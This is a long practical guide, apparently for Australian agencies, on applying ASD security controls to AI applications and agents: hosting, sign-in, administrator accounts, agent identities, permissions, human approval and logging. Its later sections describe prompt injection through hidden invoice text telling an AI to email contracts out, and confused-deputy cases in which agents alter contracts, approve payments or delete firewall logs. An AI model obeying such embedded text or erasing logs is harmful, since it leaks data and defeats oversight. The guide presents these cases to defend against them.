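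Under the Hosting Certification Framework, Home Affairs certifies cloud operators and data centres that hold government data. The advisory lists 16 certified providers, including AWS, Google and Microsoft. The higher of the framework's two levels, "certified strategic", requires a provider to let the government set conditions on its ownership and control, according to iTnews' *Govt certifies first four 'strategic' cloud providers*. The first four providers certified at this level, AWS, Vault Cloud, Sliced Tech and AUCloud, gained approval to hold PROTECTED data. The certificate covers only the host, so a department still has to examine the AI service running there and who can sign in to it.

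The provider list predates PSPF Release 2026, and the framework is changing. *Government to strengthen security and governance rules for cloud, data hosting platforms* (Gliddon, 2026) reports that Home Affairs began consulting certified providers in April on a revised deed, the agreement that sets out their obligations. A department should therefore check its provider's current status before signing a contract. Critical-sector operators have a related duty under rules issued in June 2026, which cover major suppliers' foreign-ownership risks, according to techpartner.news' *Australian government issues new critical infrastructure rules*.

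Policy at PROTECTED is less settled. iTnews' *Home Affairs to unleash AI on sensitive government data* reported that Home Affairs was still discussing its PROTECTED rules with suppliers in late 2025. Some agencies already use AI at that level under their own authorisation. A copy of Finance's AI statement held by ANU Cybernetics places Microsoft 365 Copilot inside the department's PROTECTED network.

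ISM-1529 requires outsourced cloud services at SECRET and TOP SECRET to run in either a community cloud, which is shared by organisations with common needs, or a private cloud, which serves one organisation. That excludes a vendor's ordinary online service and a normal commercial region, because both serve the general public. An operator could still build a separate cloud for government, or a department could run the model on its own isolated network.

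### Web search and outside connectors

ISM-2112 affects everyday use more than any other limit on hosting, because it bars AI applications at OFFICIAL: Sensitive and above from directly searching the web or other public sources. Search queries can disclose sensitive information. For example, if an employee asks for help with a confidential plan to close two regional offices, the application might look for background by searching the web for the towns' names and "office closure", which would give the search company the substance of the plan.

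Finance's internal rules follow similar reasoning, although the department wrote them in March and April 2026, before ASD issued the control. IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* reports that data classification determines which tool staff may use. Staff may not enter sensitive or PROTECTED information into Copilot's web mode. Digital Watch's *Australian Finance Department releases internal AI guidance* reports that they may use such information in work mode, which runs within the department's own systems, once they have registered the use.

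Such a rule depends on each employee picking the right mode. ISM-2112 is stricter because it requires the organisation to disable the ability altogether. If one application has both modes, an organisation reading the control cautiously would switch off web mode for everyone who handles classified data and offer web search for OFFICIAL work in a separate tool.

The word "directly" leaves some room for indirect access. Administrators could copy legislation and public guidance into the system each night and let the application search the copy, so that no prompt leaves the system. GovAI Chat currently accesses a list of trusted websites, such as those ending in .gov.au. This is acceptable at OFFICIAL but would probably need to change at PROTECTED, because a trusted public website is still an external public source.

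The control is harder to interpret for connectors to outside services. Its wording covers only "external public data sources", which excludes a private project-tracking service. However, in the explanation above the control, the Australian Signals Directorate also warns about third-party cloud services and application programming interfaces (APIs), the channels through which programs exchange data. A request to a private service can carry classified text out of the system, just as a web search can. It is safer to disconnect such a service from the AI application unless the department has authorised the service to hold data at the same classification.

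### Drawing the system boundary

The system boundary separates what the authorising officer approves as one system from everything that system exchanges data with. It also affects what agents may do alone, because ASD gives transferring data outside the boundary as an example of an action that should need human approval under ISM-2113. If the department draws the boundary too widely, an agent could send a file to another company without anyone having to approve it.

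For the invented department, the boundary should contain:

- the sign-in service, with the accounts of the 3,000 staff users and 25 administrators
- the chat and coding applications
- the 40 agents, their credentials and their tools
- the connected file stores and mailboxes, and any search index built from them
- the model service in the Australian cloud region, and the network path to it
- the logs and backups that contain prompts or outputs.

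The operator's internal management systems and any support channel to the model vendor are outside the system boundary. The system description should still show them and name the company responsible for each, because the people who use them may be able to reach the model service.

Three other connections are easy to miss. The first is the group of 30 third-party app connections. An app that staff approved years ago for calendars or document signing may still have OAuth consent, a standing permission, to read files that the AI application also uses. Each app needs to be shown on the diagram, along with a decision about whether it may stay connected at PROTECTED.

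Requests that overflow to another region are harder to spot because nothing changes on the employee's screen. The department's diagram may show one model service in Sydney while the operator's settings allow processing in Singapore or the United States at busy times. An administrator should check those settings against the regions in the contract, and check them again whenever the department adopts a new model.

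The third is the feed of security logs that many organisations send to an outside monitoring company. A feed of sign-in times reveals fairly little. If the department later turns on full prompt logging, the same feed starts carrying PROTECTED text, and the monitoring company's analysts can read it without an account on the AI system.

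## How staff sign in and what they may use

A department decides which employees may use its system and confirms their identity each time they sign in. The vendor of a frontier model may also reserve its most capable models for customers it has vetted, so an employee fully approved by the department may still be unable to use some models.

### Clearance, approval and an account

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for system access* (2026) require several steps before an employee first signs in. Her department screens her and, where necessary, confirms that she holds a security clearance (ISM-0434). The Protective Security Policy Framework sets the clearance level: Baseline for ongoing access to PROTECTED information, Negative Vetting 1 for SECRET and Negative Vetting 2 for TOP SECRET. She also receives any briefings she needs (ISM-0435) and agrees to the system's usage policy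 (ISM-1865).

Her manager or another appropriate authority then validates her request for access, under ISM-0405 for ordinary access and ISM-1507 for privileged access. Buying 3,000 licences does not count as validation, but the hypothetical department could let managers approve whole teams at once, as long as somebody checks that each person has a genuine business need.

ISM-1852 limits each person's access to what their job requires. An AI application makes files with old permission mistakes much easier to find by accident. Suppose the personnel branch once left a draft redundancy list in a folder that all staff can open. Someone would previously have had to know where to look, but now an employee who asks the application about changes to her team may get the list in the answer. The department should therefore correct folder permissions before it connects a file store to the application.

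Temporary access is harder to arrange for the same reason. Someone without the usual clearance or briefing may use a system only if the department restricts them to the data they need (ISM-0441). An assistant that searches every connected store works against that restriction, so the department would probably have to give this person a version connected to only one or two stores. Under ISM-0409, foreign nationals may not access SECRET and TOP SECRET systems that hold Australian Eyes Only data unless effective controls make that data inaccessible to them. If a search index mixes such data with other files, the application has to filter out the restricted passages before they reach a foreign national's prompt.

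Each person needs to be uniquely identifiable (ISM-0414). ASD allows shared accounts only if they are strictly controlled and the department can still tell who used them (ISM-0415). A team that buys one chatbot subscription and shares the password would breach both controls.

Attackers can also try to get an account by requesting one. ISM-1593 requires people to provide evidence of their identity when they first request credentials, and again for resets, temporary disabling and re-enrolment. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for personnel security* (2026) warn that attackers can now use synthetic voice and video to imitate employees convincingly. If an executive video-calls the help desk to say she has lost her phone, ISM-2126, new in September, requires the staff member to confirm her identity through a method agreed beforehand, or an independent trusted channel, before changing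 the account.

### Multi-factor authentication and passwords

A fake sign-in page can ask for a six-digit code and pass it to the real site within seconds. Passkeys and security keys prevent this by signing a challenge with a stored private key and tying the response to the web address the user is visiting. The real site rejects a response made for a fake address, so this kind of sign-in counts as phishing-resistant.

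ISM-1504 requires multi-factor authentication for the organisation's own online services that handle sensitive data, and ISM-1679 requires it for third parties' services, such as a vendor's AI chat website. ISM-1872 requires multi-factor authentication for online services to be phishing-resistant, and ISM-1682 requires the same for people signing in to systems, including isolated ones. A department that has built a chat application in a rented cloud account therefore needs phishing-resistant authentication whether the service counts as its own or a third party's.

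ISM-2011 requires organisations to disable weaker sign-in methods for anyone who has a phishing-resistant one. If the sign-in page still offers a text-message code to an employee with a security key, an attacker will target the code. The control is outside the Essential Eight, so a department could reach Maturity Level 2 with the weaker option still switched on. The maturity levels may not last, as iTnews' *ASD's Essential Eight replacement moves away from maturity ladder* reports that organisations will instead report their security area by area.

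ISM-1920 prevents people from enrolling in multi-factor authentication from untrustworthy devices. Without this control, someone with a stolen password might be able to register their own security key.

Some sign-in arrangements still use a password as one factor, for example alongside a smart card. The minimum password length depends on the classification and on whether there is a second factor.

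| System | Password used with another factor | Password alone |
|---|---|---|
| Non-classified, OFFICIAL: Sensitive and PROTECTED | 6 characters (ISM-1559) | 15 characters (ISM-0421) |
| SECRET | 8 characters (ISM-1560) | 17 characters (ISM-1557) |
| TOP SECRET | 10 characters (ISM-1561) | 20 characters (ISM-0422) |

The last column is only for systems that cannot support multi-factor authentication (ISM-0417), which any recently built AI service should support. In December 2025 the Australian Signals Directorate reversed its advice on password complexity, telling organisations not to impose requirements such as a compulsory symbol, and stopped recommending scheduled password changes. It also ruled out passwords that appear on lists of common or compromised passwords.

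Under ISM-2136, also added in September, the sign-in service checks context as well as credentials. It can use the device's condition, the strength of the authentication, the account's privileges and the user's behaviour to decide whether to admit the user, ask them to authenticate again or refuse access. ASD cautions that location is a weak signal on its own because attackers increasingly route their traffic through home internet addresses and compromised devices.

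The most revealing behaviour on an AI service often comes after sign-in. For example, an employee who usually asks the assistant three questions a day might suddenly have it summarise 400 contracts at two in the morning. The sign-in service will detect the unusual hour, but it can't detect the unusual request unless the department also sends it the AI application's activity logs.

### Sessions and stolen tokens

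Under ISM-0428, a service locks a session after at most 15 minutes of inactivity or 12 hours in total. The employee must use all her authentication factors to unlock it. ISM-2012 applies the same 15-minute limit to the computer's screen, and under ISM-0853 the department ends interactive sessions and restarts workstations at least daily.

The idle limit is based on the person's inactivity. If a staff member asks for a long report and goes to lunch, the model can keep working on the server, as long as the lock hides the result until they sign in again. But the daily restart will interrupt a coding task on their own workstation, so the department would do better to run overnight work on a server under an agent's own identity.

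Once the employee has signed in, her browser holds a token or session cookie that proves it. Malware can copy it, letting an attacker use it elsewhere without a password or security key. In an AI application, the attacker could read her past conversations and search every file she can open.

ISM-2147 calls for tokens and cookies to be cryptographically bound to the device they were issued to, so that a copy should not work on another computer. Under ISM-2148, the department also cancels active sessions and tokens when it resets credentials, suspects a compromise, detects a high-risk sign-in or finds that a device no longer meets its requirements. The department can configure its own sign-in service to do this, but an AI application usually issues its own cookie, so the department should ask the supplier whether the application binds that cookie to the device too.

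### What single sign-on leaves open

With single sign-on, the AI application sends the employee's browser to the department's sign-in service, which authenticates her and returns a signed message that identifies her. This handles much of the authentication but very little of the decision about what she should be allowed to use.

| Step | What the sign-in service can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
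| Clearance and approval | Admit only people in an approved group | Someone must check the clearance and validate the request before adding a person to the group |
| Unique account | Supply one identity for every connected application | Administrators must close any separate accounts in the AI application |
| Multi-factor authentication | Require a passkey or security key | Administrators must switch off the application's own password page, in line with ISM-1919 |
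| Risk-based decisions | Assess the device and the sign-in | The application must supply information about behaviour after sign-in |
| Session limits | End its own session | The application must lock its session too |
| Device-bound tokens | Bind the tokens it issues | The application must bind its own cookies |
| Permissions | Pass on the person's role | The application must apply that role to files, tools and models |

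When the AI application locks an employee's session, it sends her back to the sign-in service. If that service still has a live session for her, it may let her back in without requiring her to authenticate. To satisfy ISM-0428, administrators need to configure the application to require a fresh sign-in with all factors.

Personal API keys can bypass single sign-on. Each key is a long secret that lets an employee's scripts call the model directly, and it may keep working after the department locks her account. The department should turn these keys off unless staff need them.

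### Administrator accounts

Each of the hypothetical department's 25 administrators needs a dedicated account for privileged work (ISM-0445) and an ordinary one for email and the chat application. ISM-1263 calls for separate privileged accounts for individual server applications, so someone who administers both the search and log servers would need two. ISM-1173 requires multi-factor authentication for all privileged human users.

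ISM-1649 adds just-in-time administration, in which administrators receive elevated rights for a particular task and lose them afterwards. An attacker who steals an account between tasks can do much less with it. The Essential Eight includes this measure only at Maturity Level 3, so a department aiming for Level 2 has more room to decide against it, although the control still applies at every classification.

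In its advice on restricting administrative privileges, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) rejects giving an ordinary account temporary administrative rights. During the task, the account that opens email attachments could also change the system. This practice can look like just-in-time access, but in a just-in-time arrangement that also follows ISM-0445, the temporary rights go to the administrator's dedicated account. ASD also says that reducing the number of privileged accounts is not enough on its own.

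Administrators also need a separate working environment. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for system management* (December 2025) recommend a dedicated physical workstation as the most secure option. Ordinary accounts cannot sign in to the administrative environment (ISM-1688), and privileged accounts other than local administrator accounts cannot sign in to the ordinary one (ISM-1689). If both environments share a computer, the administrative one must not run as a virtual machine inside the ordinary one (ISM-1687), where malware could interfere with it.

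Single sign-on creates a further risk, because a fault in the sign-in service could lock out the people who have to repair it. The department therefore keeps "break glass" accounts, which have the highest privileges and bypass the normal sign-in process. Administrators may use them only when normal authentication is unavailable (ISM-1611), and only for specific authorised activities (ISM-1612). The department tests emergency access when first setting it up and after any fundamental infrastructure change (ISM-1610). Moving the AI application to a new sign-in service would be a good reason to test it again.

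### When an administrator wants a coding assistant

Suppose one of the 25 administrators wants an online coding assistant to help her write a script that corrects folder permissions. ISM-1175 prevents privileged accounts from reaching the internet, email and web services unless the department has explicitly authorised them to use online services. ISM-1883 limits those authorised accounts strictly to what their users' duties require.

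An administrator could argue that writing scripts is one of her duties and that the department should authorise the assistant. Other guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) takes a narrower view of the exemption. Its advice on administrative privileges allows internet access only where managing cloud services explicitly requires it. *Restrict administrative privileges*, a template for systems built on ASD's cloud blueprint, includes sample text that lets privileged accounts reach only the relevant Microsoft management portals. An administrator needs the console to manage a cloud service, but she can write a script from another account. The narrower reading is therefore safer to take into an assessment.

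Security is also a good reason for the ban. An online coding assistant may read web pages, public code and documentation, any of which could contain hidden instructions. Some assistants also run commands with the rights of the person who started them. If an assistant followed a hidden instruction in a privileged session, it could change permissions across the department.

The simplest solution is to use the assistant from her ordinary account, with made-up names for folders and servers. She reads the finished script, tests it on a few dummy folders, and moves it into the administrative environment through the department's approved transfer process. If the script fails, she may want to paste in the error message, which may contain real server names. She can do that only if the department has authorised the assistant to handle information at the message's classification.

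Running a model inside the administrative environment, with no route to the internet, would remove the need to copy material between environments. The model would probably be weaker than the best online models, and someone would have to maintain it. The department could instead open a private connection from the administrative environment to its model service in the cloud region. This would avoid the public internet but create a path out of infrastructure that ISM-1385 requires to be segregated from the wider network, so the authorising officer would have to consider the risk explicitly.

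Some cloud consoles now include a chat assistant. Permission to administer cloud services through the console should not automatically include the assistant, because ISM-1883 limits access to what the job requires.

A command-line assistant may fail to sign in even from an ordinary account. Many of these tools use device code authentication, in which the tool displays a short code for the user to enter in a browser. Attackers exploit this method by persuading someone to enter a code from the attacker's own session, which signs the attacker in. ISM-2140 requires organisations to disable the method unless they need it, in which case they must restrict it to authorised accounts and managed devices.

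### The usage policy and personal accounts

ISM-2074 calls for a usage policy on general-purpose AI but leaves the content to the organisation. One example of such a policy is the UK Department for Work and Pensions' *artificial intelligence security policy*, which sets out users' responsibilities when they use AI tools for official business. It aims to ensure that staff follow data protection processes, are accountable for their use of AI, produce accurate information and are open about using the tools.

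For the hypothetical department, a useful policy would answer these questions:

- Which AI applications may staff use, and up to what classification?
- May they use a personal account for any work at all?
- Who approves a new tool, or a new connection to an existing one?
- When must a person check the output or disclose that AI produced it?
- Whom should staff tell if they paste something into the wrong tool?

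The annual security training under ISM-0252 already covers authorised use of systems, so the department can explain the answers there.

Under ISM-0820, organisations advise staff not to post work-related information on unauthorised online services, and ASD's explanation mentions AI tools by name. ISM-0824 extends this advice to sending and receiving files. Under ISM-1146, organisations advise staff to keep personal and work accounts separate. These controls cover only advice, so a department could comply while its staff continued to paste documents into personal chatbots. To stop this, it would also need technical measures, such as a web filter that blocks unapproved AI services.

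Staff will sometimes disclose work information during tasks that don't feel like work. An employee who asks a chatbot at home to improve her CV may reveal her clearance and the system she administers. Under ISM-2104, the organisation advises staff not to post information about their clearances, and under ISM-2105 and ISM-2106 it advises them to limit what they post about their duties and skills. In PSPF Release 2026, the Department of Home Affairs also strengthened its restrictions on posting clearance information.

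When staff use personal accounts, the department loses every sign-in control described above. Consumer terms may also let the vendor train on prompts. ISM-2103 requires the data owner's consent, which an employee who accepts those terms has probably not obtained.

Under ISM-0820, organisations ask staff to report when they have posted more in a public tool than they are allowed to. The employee may be the only person who can open the account, delete the conversation and say exactly what they disclosed. Fewer staff will report their mistakes if the organisation punishes every one.

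### The vendor's own checks

A model that is good at finding software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, so some vendors restrict who may use their strongest cyber models. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and offered it through its Project Glasswing programme to selected technology companies and other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

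OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 and relies more on verifying identity. Individuals verify their identity with OpenAI, while a company can request access for a whole team through its OpenAI representative. In April OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber for customers in the highest tiers. This version of its model refuses fewer requests for defensive security work.

It is usually better for government staff to apply as an organisation, because an individual check gives a foreign company a record that links a named public servant to security work. ASD's advice about disclosing duties and clearances does not prohibit a check that the department has approved, but the concern behind that advice still applies. If the department applies for a team, it can try to settle in the contract what identity information the vendor collects, where the vendor stores it and when the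 vendor deletes it. Each team member still needs their own account, because a shared login would conflict with ISM-0414.

Vendor verification does not replace a security clearance. A consultant verified by OpenAI may have no right to see PROTECTED files, and an analyst with a Negative Vetting 1 clearance may work for an agency that Anthropic has not accepted. Many employees of energy and water companies hold no government clearance, so these companies may have to rely on their own background checks and on evidence of their role in running critical infrastructure.

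The vendor may also want to monitor customers' use of a restricted model. OpenAI said in April that its more permissive cyber models could come with limits on zero data retention, under which the vendor keeps no prompts or outputs. Such limits are a reasonable precaution against misuse, but a department handling PROTECTED source code has equally good reason to refuse them. It might use the restricted model only on open-source components and examine its own code with a model inside its system boundary.

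Policy Advisory 001-2026 states that agencies can stay secure without joining these programmes. iTnews names Mythos as one of the models they do not need for this.

### The US curbs of mid-2026

A customer that has passed every check can still lose access to a model. In June 2026, US export restrictions interrupted access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The freeze lasted three weeks, according to iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models*. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

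An Australian cloud region may offer little protection against such an order, because an American vendor or cloud operator would still have to obey US law. A department with a copy of the weights on an isolated network could physically keep the model running, though its licence or the order might forbid that.

iTnews' *Foreign control of AI vendors a board-level risk, ASD says* reports on later guidance that treats dependence on foreign vendors as a matter for boards. A board could start by asking which work would stop if a model disappeared for three weeks. For that work, the department should authorise and test a second model in advance, preferably from a vendor in another country, because one US order could affect several American companies. The usage policy should name the replacement, or staff who lose a tool in the middle of a task may turn to their personal accounts.

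## Identities and permissions for AI agents

An AI agent cannot touch a security key or scan a fingerprint, so it cannot sign in the way staff do. In September 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) limited 37 controls, 14 of them on multi-factor authentication, to "human users". Agents are still subject to ASD's general controls on users, which also apply to services, applications and workloads (programs that run on a server or in a cloud account without a person operating them).

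ASD's change paper gives no reason for the new wording, but its definition of multi-factor authentication suggests one. The factors are something people know, something they have and something they are. An agent has no body, so it can't supply the third, and its password and one-time code generator would probably be stored together, where an intruder who could copy one could copy both. Because ASD counts agents as users, the old wording, read literally, would still have required departments to set this up.

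ISM-1546 still requires every user to authenticate before gaining access. The table pairs controls for staff with the controls that serve the same purpose for agents.

| Purpose | Staff | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users apart | A unique account (ISM-0414) | An identity separate from staff accounts and other agents (ISM-2133) |
| Proving identity | Phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication (ISM-1682) | Short-lived credentials that no other program shares (ISM-2141, ISM-2143) |
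| Recording who has access | An authorisation record (ISM-0407) | An entry in the agent register (ISM-2134, ISM-2135) |
| Limiting access | Only what the person's duties require (ISM-1852) | The fewest tools and permissions the task allows (ISM-2156, ISM-2157) |
| Closing unattended sessions | A lock after 15 minutes of inactivity (ISM-0428) | No direct equivalent, though an expiring credential does part of the job |

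None of the agent controls adds a second proof of identity. Someone who steals an agent's credential can use it until it expires, so the controls mainly limit how long the credential works and how much it gives access to.

### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

Under ISM-2133, an AI agent has its own identity, so an investigator can distinguish its actions from those of its user and of other agents. If an agent instead used a policy officer's account and moved a file to the wrong folder, the log would show that the officer moved it. ASD expects organisations to manage agent identities like service accounts, which ordinary server programs use, and to disable them once nobody needs them.

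*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which Australia and four other countries issued in May, recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic keys or certificate. When an agent calls a service or another agent, both sides should present certificates so that neither relies on a name alone.

Under ISM-2141, short-lived credentials are preferred to long-lived ones. In a typical cloud arrangement, the platform running the agent confirms to the sign-in service which program is making the request. The sign-in service matches the program to a known identity and issues a token, which might last one hour and give access to one file store. When the token expires, the agent's software requests another. An attacker who finds a copy of the expired token in a log file the next day cannot use it. However, an attacker who controls the agent can keep requesting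 new tokens until an administrator disables the identity.

Some services accept only a static key, as GovAI's Model Brokerage does. ISM-2142 requires organisations to manage such keys centrally in a credential or secrets management tool. ISM-2143 prohibits sharing a credential between applications, or between test and production environments. If the hypothetical department's 40 agents all used one key, cancelling it to stop a faulty agent would also stop the other 39. Keys also leak through source code, so ISM-2030, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for software development* (2026), calls for scanning every code change and blocking any that contains a credential.

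The three controls on credentials refer to "applications and workloads". This wording probably covers AI agents, because an agent runs as an application and the joint guide recommends credentials that expire when the job ends. A supplier could argue that the controls leave agents out because ASD lists them as a separate kind of non-human user, but this is a weak argument.

Some older controls refer to accounts instead of people, so they also apply to agents. Under ISM-1175, for example, an agent that can change permissions should not also read incoming email unless the department has explicitly authorised its account to use online services.

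### The agent register

Staff can create agents quickly, often without involving the team that normally approves software. ISM-2134 requires an organisation to keep a register of its agents and verify it regularly, and ISM-2135 lists what each entry must contain. An entry for one of the hypothetical department's agents might look like this:

| Required field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Unique identifier | AGENT-017 |
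| Owner and business purpose | Director of procurement; lists contracts that expire within 90 days |
| Identities assigned to it | One in the department's sign-in service and one in its cloud account |
| User accounts and credentials | No staff accounts; a one-hour token for the contracts store |
| Tools, permissions and data | Search and read tools; read-only access to the contracts store |

The Australian Signals Directorate suggests also recording the model and its version. This is worth doing because a model update can change what an agent does even if nobody has changed its permissions.

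ASD does not set an interval for verifying the register. It is useful to compare the register with the identities in the sign-in service, the approved app connections and the list of issued keys. If a live identity has no entry, its agent is unauthorised or somebody forgot to record it. If the owner listed in an entry has left, the agent may have been abandoned.

In the joint guide, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend denying access to any agent or key missing from the register. An employee's unapproved agent would then fail on its first request, whereas under the ISM alone it might run until the next check. The stricter design is better for a large department because it does not depend on people remembering to update a list.

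Neither document makes clear how to register sub-agents, which some agents create to handle part of a task. ISM-2133 covers "each AI agent", but a sub-agent may exist for less than a minute. The joint guide advises against letting agents delegate work without approval, an expiry time and a record of who granted what. A department could register the parent agent and the kinds of sub-agent it may create, then give each sub-agent its own temporary identity in the logs. It should agree on this interpretation with its assessor first.

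### Combining the user's permissions with the agent's

ISM-2156 limits an agent to the tools, functions and permissions it needs for its purpose. The procurement agent above needs to search and read, so it should have no tool for sending email. When a person uses the agent, ISM-2157 limits each tool to what both that person's access and the agent's authorisation for the task allow.

In mathematical terms, the result is the intersection of two sets. Suppose an employee may read folders A, B and C, and the agent's task allows it to read B, C and D:

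- employee's permissions: U = {A, B, C}
- task's permissions: T = {B, C, D}
- agent's effective permissions: U ∩ T = {B, C}

The agent cannot read A, because the task does not need it, or D, because the employee is not allowed to see it. The same calculation works for other actions if each member of the set pairs an action with a folder. For example, if an employee who can edit C uses an agent that can only read C, the agent cannot change anything there.

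Two simpler designs produce different results:

| Design | Folders the agent can read | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both sets of permissions, as in ISM-2157 | B and C | Neither of the two problems below |
| The agent inherits the employee's account | A, B and C | A mistake or hidden instruction can expose A, and the log names only the employee |
| All agents run on one powerful service account | A, B, C, D and every other folder | The employee can get the contents of D by asking the agent |

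In the last problem, known as the confused deputy, a program with more authority than its user misuses that authority on the user's behalf. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, then sends requests that make the agent alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted identity performed every action.

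In another of their scenarios, an agent installs software patches and can write to files across the organisation's computers. An employee outside the IT team asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. Under ISM-2157, it could not have deleted the logs, because the employee has no right to delete them.

The employee probably has no right to install patches either, so applying ISM-2157 strictly would block the legitimate part of the request too. This is a drawback, since many organisations want agents to do things that staff cannot do themselves. The department could give employees a narrow right to request an approved patch and have a conventional program install it. The agent would then pass on the request without holding broad rights over every computer.

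The intersection can also change during a task. If the employee loses access to C at noon, the agent should be able to read only B from then on. The joint guide describes a customer-support agent that keeps using permissions it checked at start-up, which lets an attacker reach account functions that should require a fresh check. The department should therefore calculate the intersection for each tool call.

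Agents that run on a schedule have no invoking user. Treating the owner as the invoking user would technically satisfy ISM-2157, but a senior owner may have broad access, which the agent would then share. It is safer to give the agent a small, fixed set of permissions and send its output only to people who have access to the underlying files.

### Instructions hidden in outside content

A model receives its instructions and the documents it is working on as text, and it can mistake text in a document for an instruction. Attacks that exploit this are called indirect prompt injection. For example, a supplier might send an invoice with white text on a white background that tells any AI system to email the contract list to an outside address. The employee sees an ordinary invoice, but the agent reads the hidden text and may follow it.

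ISM-2158 requires organisations to clearly separate outside content from system instructions, validate and sanitise it, and still treat it as untrusted. The content must not be able to change the agent's instructions, security policies, access controls, tool permissions or approval requirements. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, filtering reduces this risk but cannot eliminate it.

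The department should therefore enforce permissions and approvals in ordinary software outside the model. If the filter misses the hidden sentence in the invoice, the procurement agent still has no email tool and can read only the contracts store. The attack could still do harm, for instance by making the agent leave a contract out of its list, and someone would have to compare the list with the contracts store to discover the omission.

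At PROTECTED, ISM-2112 disables direct web access, which removes one source of hidden instructions. They can still arrive in email or in documents from outside the department. The agent should treat an attachment as outside content even after an employee saves it to an internal folder, because saving it there does not make it trustworthy.

### App connections and device codes

Third-party agents often enter an organisation through OAuth consent. For example, an employee tries a meeting assistant and clicks "allow" when it requests access to her calendar and mailbox. The sign-in service then gives the assistant's supplier a token that works without her password. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that the token can survive a password reset, so a reset may not remove an app she was tricked into approving.

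ISM-2137 allows only an authorised administrator to grant this consent. Before approving an assistant, the administrator should check whether it will read one person's mailbox or everyone's. An app with standing access to every mailbox has the same weakness as the powerful service account described above. If the app chooses and carries out actions on the department's data, it also fits the definition of an AI agent and should be in the register.

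An approved app can become dangerous later if an attacker breaks into the supplier and uses the app's existing tokens. ISM-2139 therefore requires central logging of consents, each token the sign-in service issues, and how apps use those tokens. For the hypothetical department's 30 connections, these logs might show a calendar app suddenly reading thousands of documents. The department must also review the consents every six months.

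Device codes, which are disabled by default under ISM-2140, let an agent on a server with no browser get a token after an employee enters the code on her laptop. That token represents the employee, so the agent acts under her identity. Issuing the agent its own credential keeps the two identities separate and avoids the risk of someone entering an attacker's code.

### Human approval

The Australian Signals Directorate gives five kinds of example of the sensitive or high-impact actions that need human approval under ISM-2113:

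- changing privileges
- disabling security controls
- making financial commitments
- transferring data outside the system boundary
- doing anything else that is irreversible.

The application should show the approver the proposed action, its target, the data it would disclose and the expected consequences. Before an agent sends a file outside the department, for example, the approver should see which file it is, its classification, who would receive it and a notice that the department cannot retrieve it after sending. A button marked "Allow agent to continue?" would not provide enough information. ASD suggests requiring two approvers for exceptionally consequential actions.

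In the joint guide, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that designers or operators decide which actions need approval. If the model made that decision, a hidden instruction could cause it to treat a transfer as routine. They also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person reviews it.

ASD does not specify who should approve each action. If the employee who made the request also approves the action, they will catch many of the agent's mistakes, but this will not stop a dishonest employee. For payments, permission changes and log deletion, the department should require approval from someone else with authority over the action.

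### Baselines and logs

Under ISM-2114, organisations establish a baseline of expected behaviour and performance for each AI application and monitor the application for deviations. The procurement agent might normally read about 60 contracts a night in ten minutes. If it reads 4,000 files, or repeatedly tries to open a folder outside its permissions, the system could alert an analyst and suspend the agent. A new model version may shift the baseline, so the department should measure it again after an update.

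ISM-2159 requires central logging of every tool call, external request and output from an agentic application, in enough detail to investigate an incident. An entry would be most useful if it showed the agent's identity, the employee it was working for, the tool, the target and the result. The joint guide advises isolating agents so that they cannot write to the logs, which stops a compromised agent from removing evidence.

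The logging rule, ISM-2159, conflicts with ISM-2123 when a chat assistant can also use tools. ISM-2123 requires departments to delete the prompts and outputs of removed chats, but ISM-2159 requires a log of the same outputs. The Australian Signals Directorate does not explain which rule prevails. A department could delete the text from the application and keep the security log for a fixed period, with access only for investigators. It should record that decision because the deletion will not be complete.

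### Advice to limit agents to low-risk tasks

The joint guide is more cautious about agents than the ISM is. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give it broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest that organisations consider whether they could simplify or drop a repetitive task before they automate it.

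The hypothetical department's agents process PROTECTED information, which is sensitive by definition, so the guide would advise against using them. Yet ASD marked its September controls on agents as applicable to PROTECTED, SECRET and TOP SECRET systems. In a 24 July statement, ASD took an intermediate position, recommending that organisations begin with lower-risk uses before expanding agents' autonomy and privileges (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026).

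If the authorising officer accepts the risk, they should give specific reasons. The risk is much easier to justify for a read-only agent that lists expiring contracts than for one that can amend them. The department could start with a few read-only agents and add permissions only when the logs show that they behave as expected. Before letting any agent change records, the department should also test whether it can stop that agent and reverse its actions.

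### Cost and approval fatigue

Critics can reasonably object that these controls cancel out the time agents save. Each agent needs an owner, an identity, a register entry and a baseline, and people have to approve its most important actions. Approvers who see too many requests may also stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

In a hypothetical case where each of the department's 40 agents makes 200 tool calls a day, approving all 8,000 calls at 30 seconds each would take almost 67 hours of staff time a day. If only 1 per cent of the calls needed approval, the work would take 40 minutes.

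ISM-2113 already excludes routine actions, and the joint guide recommends classifying actions by their impact, likelihood and reversibility. It suggests having several agents approve moderate-risk actions, and adding a person for high-risk ones. Agents running the same model may all make the same mistake, so they are a weak substitute for a person when the action is hard to undo.

Sorting actions by risk can miss a series of individually harmless steps that together have a harmful result. An agent might copy a few lines from each of 50 files into a draft and then request approval to send what looks like a short summary. Strict permissions help more than extra approvals here, because the agent cannot assemble the draft without access to the files. They also reduce the number of requests people have to read.

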